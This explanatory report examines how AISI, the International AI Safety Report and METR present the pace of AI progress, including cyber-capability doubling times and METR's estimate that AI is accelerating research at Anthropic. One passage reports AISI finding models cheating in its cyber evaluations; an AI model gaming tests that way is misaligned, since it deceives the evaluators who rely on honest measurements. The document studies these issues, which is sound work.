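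The token limit affects the slope of the trend as well as its level. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that extra tokens had rarely helped until recently, because models got stuck and stayed stuck, but that new models since November 2025 had been able to make good use of 10 to 50 times as many. The same limit therefore hardly affected the models of 2024 but held back those of 2026, which made progress look slower than it was. For models released in the year before the July study, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If those models had doubled their horizons every 4.7 months under the lower limit, the doubling time under the higher one would be about 2.9 months. AISI has not published the 2.9-month figure, which is only a rough guide to the limit's effect because the 4.7-month figure covers a slightly longer period.

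The high-budget horizons also have problems. The 14-hour estimate is longer than the longest task AISI had in May, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The two-hour estimate is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on tasks of eight hours or more under the same limit. AISI used a statistical penalty when fitting its curves in July, which may have made the estimate too short. METR had dropped a penalty from its own fits in March because it made 80% horizons too short. Failures on short tasks could also lower a model's horizon.

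AISI's scores may be too high because of cheating by models. In July, AISI announced that it had found such cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If AISI missed some cheating in earlier tests, part of the progress it measured would be improvement in cheating.

AISI now recommends reporting results at several token budgets. The right budget depends on the official's question. A fixed limit is good for comparing this year's model with last year's. An official who wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do should look at results from the highest budget available, and should ask for the token limit whenever a doubling time is reported without one.

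### How "4.7 months" became "every 4 months"

On 15 April 2026, a month before AISI published its estimate, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, gave a different one in an open letter to business leaders. They wrote in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that AISI assessed that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months before.

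The ministers' sentence does not mention task length, the 80% success level or the token limit. They had just been discussing cyber capabilities, but the sentence refers to "capabilities" in general, which AISI had not measured. The number is also different, and rounding does not explain it, because 4.7 rounds to five. AISI may have had a newer internal estimate that included Mythos Preview, which the letter discusses, but a month later it was still publishing 4.7 and saying it was too early to fit a new trend.

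If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, compared with just under sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Over three years, the growth is about 500-fold compared with 200-fold. "Every 4 months, compared to every 8" also suggests that the pace has exactly doubled, whereas a doubling time of 4.7 months would make it 1.7 times as fast.

The ministers' requests to businesses do not depend on the exact doubling time. They wanted boards to discuss cyber risk, companies to get certified under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme, and everyone to sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that protects the UK online. The letter says the government recommends the same measures against ordinary attacks. They would be just as sensible if the doubling time were eight months. The ministers cited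 the doubling time to make people hurry, and "doubling in less than half a year" would have worked equally well and been correct. The letter also mentions the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, but ties none of its provisions to the pace of AI.

Trade bodies and the press repeated the ministers' version. Computer Weekly reported that frontier model capabilities were doubling every four months. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* credits the figure to AISI's "latest report", but anyone who looked for that report in April would have found the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which gives a figure of eight months. IT Security Guru (2026) quotes Muhammad Yahya Patel of the security company Huntress, who called the letter "an alarm bell" and said the doubling time was the detail that should stop every leader. Patel included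 the qualifier "in cyber offence", which the ministers' version had omitted.

Coverage of AISI's own post in May was better, probably because journalists had the full text. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* includes the token limit and the warning against treating any single benchmark as a precise measure. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* correctly rounds the estimate to "roughly every five months" and mentions reliability, though it calls narrow tasks "operations". The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes "cyber capabilities" as doubling.

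ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* keeps nearly all the caveats but says that newer models had doubled the length of their tasks "in just 4.7 months". That describes one doubling, whereas AISI reported a rate that had held since late 2024, or about three doublings by February. Evaluators can prevent this mistake by also stating the total, for example "about an eightfold increase since late 2024".

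In June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a warning that gave no specific figure. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes them as saying that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". AISI had used the same contrast in May. The phrase is vague, but it holds whether the figure is four months, 4.7 or eight, so later revisions will not make it wrong.

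### Since May 2026

As of autumn 2026, AISI's blog listed neither a newer doubling time nor a second edition of the Trends Report, which the government had said would become a regular publication. AISI has instead published other measures of the pace of AI progress.

AISI tracks the lag between closed models, which only their developers can run, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as frontier models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow cyber tasks, but only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on cyber ranges.

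This lag is easier for defenders to use than a doubling time because it tells them roughly how many months they have before anyone can download a model with the same capability and strip out its safeguards. At the same lag, an open model as good as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warned against that inference because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps, and open models might take longer to match them. The estimate also comes from only two open models.

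The other measure is whether a model can finish a harder test. After May, AISI worked with the NCSC on tougher ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI didn't plant a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the number of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs at 12.

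AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public wouldn't get the same help. But this network did have some defences, so the result starts to fill one of the gaps AISI listed in May. It also shows how hard the pace of progress is to judge, even for the people who measure it. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". A dated forecast would have shown how far off AISI was and given officials some idea of how much to trust its next forecast.

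The NCSC is formally responsible for projecting the threat. Its autumn 2026 assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028, and NCSC assessors can use classified intelligence as well as public research. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that frontier models' progress changes their "risk calculus". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours.

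The NCSC also said that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. This is perhaps the easiest of the British statements of this trend to act on, because a manager only has to check the date on a document.

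## The International AI Safety Report and its interim updates

The International AI Safety Report is a yearly review of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for it. The UK government commissioned it and AISI hosts the secretariat, according to a press release from the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate members of an advisory panel. The report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies.

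### Overtaken before publication

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, was completed on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January 2025, OpenAI shared test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. On one of these tests, o3 reached a level that many experts, including the chair, had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note at the front of the report telling readers to assume that AI had gained capabilities since the text was completed. Footnotes beside the findings most affected, including the one on the pace of future progress, referred readers to the note. Other evaluators could easily add similar notes, but these can only cover news that arrives before publication.

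The *International AI Safety Report* began issuing short "Key Updates" to cover developments between editions. In the first update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that the field was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". That update came out on 15 October 2025 and covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The second followed on 25 November and covered risk management and technical safeguards, according to a press release from the International AI Safety Report (2025).

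Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), the report's chair and two lead writers, gave another reason in an opinion piece, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They argued that people quickly get used to new capabilities, which makes it hard for them to judge how fast AI is improving. Reasoning models were a novelty in January, but by October millions of people used them every day without commenting on it.

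No updates appeared for almost nine months after the first edition, and then two updates and a new edition came out in less than four months.

The cost of a long gap is easy to calculate. The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025 and came out on 3 February 2026, so its evidence was already about two months old. If the next edition takes a year, readers will be relying on evidence that is 14 months old by the end. With a lag of L months before publication, P months between publications and a doubling time of D months, the quantity will by then have grown by a factor of

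2^((L + P)/D)

The table uses a two-month lag.

| Time between publications | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.3 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 times | 9.5 times | 15 times |
| 6 months | 2.2 times | 3.6 times | 4.7 times |
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |

Publishing twice a year helps far more than speeding up the review, because cutting the lag to one month would lower the 9.5 in the top row only to about 8. The review also gives the report some of its standing, since the governments' nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups all comment on a draft.

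Printing a growth rate beside the latest result also helps, even if the rate is wrong. Suppose task length doubles every 4.3 months, but the report gives a doubling time of seven months. After 14 months, task length will have grown about 9.5-fold. A reader who applies the printed rate will expect fourfold growth, while a reader who has only the old result will expect none.

### A different trend in each publication

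The trends in the January 2025 edition mostly concerned the inputs to AI models. The International AI Safety Report reported that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year and their training data 2.5-fold. If that growth continued, the largest training runs would use about 100 times as much computing power by the end of 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030.

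The October update instead described a capability trend, in which the task length at which the best models succeed half the time had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. The opinion piece, published the same day, reported a rise from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. If the end point is METR's estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, both rises imply a doubling about every four months.

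Bengio and colleagues also noted that the year's improvements came largely without bigger training runs. An official who tracked progress using the January figures would therefore have missed much of what was driving it.

The second edition changed the measure again. Near the front of *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that AI agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. "Reliably" here means 80% of the time.

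| Publication | Reported growth | What is growing | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Fourfold a year | Computing power for training | 6 months |
| October 2025 | 18 minutes to over 2 hours in a year | Task length at 50% success | About 4 months |
| February 2026 | Under 10 minutes to about 30 in a year | Task length at 80% success | 7.6 months or less |
| February 2026 | Fivefold a year | Computing power for training | 5.2 months |

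An official who remembered "over two hours" from October and read "half an hour" in February could easily think AI had got worse. AISI created the same problem for its readers when it switched success levels.

Computing power is the only one of these measures that appears in both yearly editions, and the 2026 figures for it are confusing. The summary box that opens the chapter on future capabilities gives a forecast that the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030. The next page gives a figure 24 times as large, roughly 3,000-fold, if the current trend continues. At fivefold growth a year, training runs would grow 125-fold in three years and about 3,000-fold in five. The two figures may come from different forecasts, but a reader who sees only the summary box will see only the smaller one.

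### The evidence dilemma

Both editions are meant to help policymakers with the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk. In January 2025, Bengio traced the dilemma to the speed and unpredictability of AI progress. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues put more weight on the slow arrival of evidence about AI's effects on society, and warned that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

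A trend eases this dilemma only if officials have good reason to extend it. Suppose that in February 2026 a ministry considers a rule for models that can do a full day's work at 80% success, and that the rule will take three years. Past results show only that models can't do this yet, so on those results alone the ministry might wait. But if the length of task that models can do at that success rate was half an hour in late 2025 and doubles every seven months, it will reach a full day in March 2028, almost a year before the rule takes effect. Waiting would lengthen that gap. If nobody can defend the extrapolation, the ministry still has to choose between acting too early and acting too late.

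Even a good extrapolation doesn't fully resolve the dilemma. If the ministry knew that models would do day-long programming tasks in 2028, it still wouldn't know how much harm they would cause. Specific abilities can also appear suddenly while average performance rises smoothly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

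Some rules don't require a forecast of AI capabilities. Bengio mentions safety frameworks that require specific precautions when new evidence of risk appears, and others that require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. These rules depend on accurate assessments of current capabilities, and they still have to be in place before a model reaches the capability level they are meant to address.

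### Seven months, if the trend continues

The 2026 edition plots METR's data at the 80% success level. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has doubled about every seven months, and that if this continues, the systems could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. They warn that 80% is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions, and that METR's tasks leave out difficulties such as incomplete information and coordination with others. The extrapolation is presented carefully, because the success level and the assumption that the trend continues appear next to the dates.

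The summary box at the start of the chapter is less careful. It keeps the condition but omits the 80% and changes "could" to "will be able to". Elsewhere, the report describes the "complexity" of tasks as doubling, although METR measures only how long they take people.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published on 29 January, five days before the report, gives doubling times of 4.3 months since 2023 and 2.9 months since 2024. The next table applies these rates to the projection, starting from a half-hour horizon at the end of November 2025. METR's faster rates are for 50% success, so the table assumes that the 80% horizon grows equally fast.

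| Task length at 80% success | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 2.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | August 2027 | December 2026 | August 2026 |
| 8 hours (one working day) | March 2028 | May 2027 | November 2026 |
| 24 hours (three working days) | Early 2029 | November 2027 | April 2027 |
| 167 hours (one working month) | October 2030 | Late 2028 | December 2027 |

Even with a doubling time of seven months, models would reach tasks that take three working days about a year before 2030. The report's date fits better if a day means 24 hours, since models would reach 72 hours of work in early 2030. Fox's projections are also unclear about which kind of day they mean.

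Whether "seven months" was out of date on publication depends on the period it describes. In the main text, Bengio and colleagues say that task length has doubled at this rate "for the past six years", which METR's new long-run figure still supported. The chart's caption says "in recent years", which the figures since 2023 did not support. The October update's own figures had already implied a doubling time of about four months, and ryan_greenblatt had estimated 135 days for 2025 that August.

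The task lengths were out of date too. The report gives the best 50% horizon as "just over two hours" in one place and 2.5 hours in another, but METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5.3 hours. Within days of publication, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was roughly an hour. At seven months per doubling, models would not have reached that level until the end of June, though METR's change of tasks may account for some of the difference.

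METR published its results after the evidence cut-off for the report's 2026 edition. OpenAI's o3 results had also missed the cut-off a year earlier, but the chair added a note about them. The 2026 edition has no such note, though one more sentence giving the doubling time since 2023 would have been enough.

### Four scenarios without probabilities

In 2025, Bengio wrote that further advances could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". That forecast fit any outcome and gave officials little to plan for. The 2026 executive summary is somewhat more specific, though it gives no doubling time. It says the path to 2030 is uncertain but "current trends are consistent with continued improvement". Progress could plausibly slow or plateau because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems accelerate AI research.

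Later in the report, Bengio and colleagues set out four scenarios developed by the OECD.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but make errors and need a lot of human support | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants that can use a computer and correct some of their own mistakes | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
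| Progress continues | Do many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work, like human remote workers | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible, and the report says experts have little consensus on which is most likely. It therefore tells officials to make contingency plans for several scenarios, but not how to divide their effort between them. The scenarios are still useful because each has a cause officials can watch for. For example, a sharp fall in investment would point towards a stall, and AI coding tools contributing more to AI development would point towards acceleration. METR's doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026 is evidence against a stall beginning right after 2025,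 though one could still begin later.

A seven-month doubling time leads from about eight working days at the start of 2030 to a working month by that October, so the third scenario is compatible with the projection of "several days" by 2030, although the two seem to conflict. Officials planning for 2030 need to know whether a projection refers to the start or the end of the year.

The report does quote some probabilities for acceleration, from a pilot study. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting all kinds of events. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Officials would have learned more from a figure like this beside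 each scenario than from the word "plausible", even though the forecasters' estimates differed so much.

### What governments did with it

Governments have said more about the report's purpose than about how they have used it. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, calls it "an essential tool for policymakers and world leaders" and looks forward to its presentation at the AI Impact Summit in India. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that it should help countries shape national strategies. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources republished it to support "informed policymaking". None of the three names a law, budget or decision that the report changed. It may have influenced some without anyone saying so, especially since it makes no recommendations for governments to adopt or reject.

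The United States, whose companies develop most frontier models, had a Commerce Department official on the 2025 panel but does not appear on the 2026 list. The count on Bengio's website is now 29 nations. At the launch of the second edition, Bengio said the ball was "in policymakers' hands", which Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) used as its headline.

No Key Update seems to have followed the second edition. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page for the *First key update* (2025), last revised in June 2026, mentions only the two from 2025. At METR's latest rate, task length would have grown about sevenfold in the ten months after February 2026, so the case for an update was at least as strong as in 2025.

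The International AI Safety Report and its Key Updates can't include trends before evaluators measure them. METR updates its results page between papers, but warns that it may test a new model late or not at all. In February, METR described even its enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated", and its measurements above 16 hours stayed unreliable until November. A Key Update that summer therefore could not have reported how fast METR's trend was still rising.

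## Anthropic's threshold for the speed of AI progress

Most AI thresholds concern a level of capability, or a proxy for it such as the amount of computation used in training. Anthropic has also set a threshold for the speed of progress, in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. The policy is a voluntary set of rules for developing and releasing more capable models. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is roughly the threshold. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so officials who want to know whether the company has crossed the threshold largely have to rely on METR's judgment.

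### Twice the fastest earlier rate

The policy calls its threshold "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic will consider it met when two things are true:

1. Anthropic observes or expects that overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI research.
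2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic only has to expect the doubling, so a forecast is enough to meet the first condition. But the threshold is harder to reach because the comparison is with the fastest earlier rate instead of the average. The second condition is fairly easy to meet, since the explanation only has to be plausible.

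A threshold for speed is useful because crossing it shows that people have less time to prepare than they planned. If a company expected a year between two levels of capability and the pace of progress then doubles, it has six months to prepare its safeguards. If AI is causing the speed-up, better models may shorten the next gap further. But the threshold is relative to Anthropic's past rate of progress, so a company that had always improved its models very quickly might never cross it.

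In the filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors could read this as good news as well as a warning, since *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, as the company's core business plan. A number would have helped officials more, because they can't tell from "may imminently" whether Anthropic's current estimate is 1.5 or 1.95 times the earlier rate.

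### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR called its access to internal data "unprecedented", but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

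The main evidence METR could publish is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which also covers models Anthropic hasn't released. METR compared how fast the scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since then.

| Estimate | Recent rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
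| AECI, other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The ranges in the table measure different things. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers the statistical error in one analysis. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the estimate varies when METR changes the analysis. METR's overall range, 1.3 to 3, is a judgement that also draws on the redacted evidence.

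If we treat the 95% interval as a lopsided bell curve, the AECI gives roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is 2 or higher and a very high chance that it is above 1.5. So the public series is good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but it isn't enough to determine whether the company's pace has doubled. METR's overall figure of 2 must therefore be based partly on evidence that isn't public.

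METR offered two explanations for the lower ratio of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was and so weaken the finding. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would not weaken the finding.

The AECI has other limits. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's own caveats, notes that too few benchmarks are hard enough for Claude Mythos Preview and that the score depends on which benchmarks are used. The index also mostly reflects well-specified tasks, which a computer or another model can grade. The Associated Press reports METR's warning that the speed-up might be limited to such tasks (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

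METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain and thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's two figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74). Cotra summarises Anthropic's policy as requiring that progress double and that AI be a plausible reason for it. METR's estimates come very close to meeting that condition, but its central estimates would fall short if the policy required AI alone to double the rate of progress.

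### Measuring a change of rate

Estimating an acceleration takes two rates and a break date that separates them. In the simplest version, an evaluator takes the score S at the start, at the break and at the end, and calculates

ratio = [(S_end − S_break) / (t_end − t_break)] ÷ [(S_break − S_start) / (t_break − t_start)]

where t is the date of each score. Analysts normally fit lines through all the models in each period, but the formula is enough to show why the choice of date and models matters. Suppose a developer has these seven models:

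| Month | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Released |
| 6 | 106 | Released |
| 12 | 112 | Released |
| 18 | 118 | Released |
| 21 | 127 | Released |
| 24 | 130 | Released |
| 30 | 142 | Internal only |

With the break at month 18, scores rise by 18 points in the first 18 months and 24 points in the next 12. The rate of progress therefore exactly doubles, from 12 points a year to 24, though the same models can support other answers.

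| Choice | Earlier rate (points a year) | Later rate (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break at month 18 | 12 | 24 | 2.0 |
| Break at month 21 | 15.4 | 20 | 1.3 |
| One-off jump at month 21, then a new rate | 12 | 20 | 1.7 |
| One-off jump at month 21, released models only | 12 | 12 | 1.0 |

Moving the break by three months puts the improvement at month 21 in the earlier period, which raises the earlier rate and lowers the later one. Treating that improvement as a jump takes six points out of both rates, since the model would have scored 121 on the old trend. Leaving out the internal model then removes the acceleration, because the last two released models are improving at the old rate.

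The choice of baseline also matters under Anthropic's rule. If the developer had gained 15 points in its best earlier year instead of 12, the first ratio would fall from 2.0 to 1.6. A company that wants others to trust a threshold like this should therefore fix the baseline, the break date and the list of models before it sees the results.

### Disagreement about the graph

Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models alone could support the view that capability jumped once at Mythos and the rate of progress didn't change, but that the internal models rule this out. Outsiders can't test the internal models, so they can't check the most important part of the graph.

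dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the scores quite well. Allowing ten weeks for Anthropic's researchers to start benefiting from Mythos raises this to 1.69. Leaving out Mythos models gives a recent slope of 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models, though dprkay notes that both can't continue for long because the lines would soon cross.

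On these redrawn versions with a jump, Anthropic is below its threshold. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as the earlier rate, since the recent pace is close to 30 points a year with or without a jump. Someone planning for 2027 can therefore extend the recent pace without deciding whether spring 2026 brought a jump. dprkay guesses that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that the ratio was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026.

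Some points on the graph may also be less independent than they look. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay suspects that they are different versions of the same models. Their scores differ from those of the public models by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. If dprkay is right, the two unreleased models add little new information about the trend.

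Anthropic may have sped up for a reason other than AI. In a comment posted after METR's assessment, nostalgebraist (2024, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*) points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, rather than the whole industry doubling its pace twice, and Anthropic may have got its gains from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

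This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. One of the Anthropic researchers METR quotes favours a non-AI explanation, but Anthropic redacted it. METR claims that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now, but its reasons are also redacted, so readers can't tell how well they answer nostalgebraist. The next year of scores should help, because Anthropic's scores should keep rising in a straight line if it was catching up, but the line should get steeper if AI is increasingly speeding up its own development.

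A change of leader can make an industry appear to accelerate even if no company does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay from earlier in 2026, gives revenue as an example. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the combined growth rate rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annualised eightfold in 2026. An official who hears that "AI" is speeding up should ask whether the same companies are speeding up.

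Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that, in contrast to METR's finding, Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, but Google DeepMind credited this to more computing power and investment.

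By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, was describing AI that helps build its successors as a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless something changed within weeks or the company defines "significant" strictly. Either way, METR's figure describes Anthropic, and officials shouldn't apply it to other developers.

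### What forecasters made of it

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence, so this view is based on the public report and the policy. It is reasonable if "about twice" is close enough to twice. The AECI alone doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because its ratio is 1.9 with a wide interval.

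Cotra also argues that "twice as fast" greatly understates how much AI must be helping researchers. The argument has three steps:

1. Capability depends on both better algorithms and more training computation. If computation keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If they used to supply a share s of the growth, their improvement has to speed up by a factor of (1 + s)/s. That is 3 if the share was a half and 2.5 if it was two-thirds.
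2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, a given speed-up in algorithms takes the square of that speed-up in labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra takes a range of 2 to 3 for algorithms, which gives 4 to 9 for labour.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help. Cotra's rough estimate for today is a factor of about 10.

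Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. The agreement with Cotra's result is weaker evidence than it appears, because her result depends heavily on the second step. If labour counted for two-thirds instead of half, a threefold speed-up in algorithms would take about five times the labour, rather than nine times.

Self-reports are also weak evidence. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Still, Cotra's basic point is sound, and an official who hears that progress has doubled should not assume that each researcher merely gets twice as much done.

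The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts more than it had expected to. Less than three months earlier, even its fastest model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues put METR's estimate five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of this before 2029.

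The group's methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest comes from taking its existing model and discarding every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. This method is fragile because the model had given that estimate a very low probability, and the group is itself looking for what the model got wrong. Extending the recent rate, with no further acceleration, still gives a date by the end of 2027. Most of these methods use METR's or Anthropic's own figures, so they can't confirm those figures.

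Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now finds it much more likely that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected. Davidson is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating by itself until AI far surpasses people, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down. Officials who plan for early automation of AI research should therefore not assume that this acceleration will follow.

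Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, also cites METR's finding to explain a move to much earlier dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several more forecasters who reconsidered their dates. The forecasters were largely reacting to one report, and none of them could read most of its best evidence. A minister could easily mistake a month of such announcements for a growing consensus.

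Mowshowitz was less surprised, because Anthropic's own system cards (the documents it publishes with new models) had already given ratios of at least 1.5 and about 1.7. An official who had been following the system cards would have seen the estimate rise gradually and would not have needed to change plans suddenly.

### The response in the press and in Parliament

The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". Chan and Huamani don't say in their opening that the estimate concerns well-specified tasks, but they do further down, where they also mention the redactions and the disagreements within METR's team. Lorica's summary includes the main estimate, the wider range and the figure of 1.4 in two paragraphs, so lack of space doesn't justify leaving them out.

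Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, makes a more serious mistake by describing the range of 1.3 to 3 as a warning that the pace could accelerate further by that much. METR gave the range as its uncertainty about how much the pace had already increased. A reader could multiply the existing increase by the supposed further one and expect progress at nearly six times the old rate.

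A more careful sentence would be: "METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic has improved its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the previous 19 months, though the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times, and much of the evidence is confidential."

The sharpest official response came from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. On 27 November its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic to provide the full report or explain each redaction by 4 December. White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied for the company on the day of the deadline in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic "broadly" agreed with METR's conclusions and called them serious, but refused to hand over the redacted material, which it said could help other developers move faster. White accepted that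 this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

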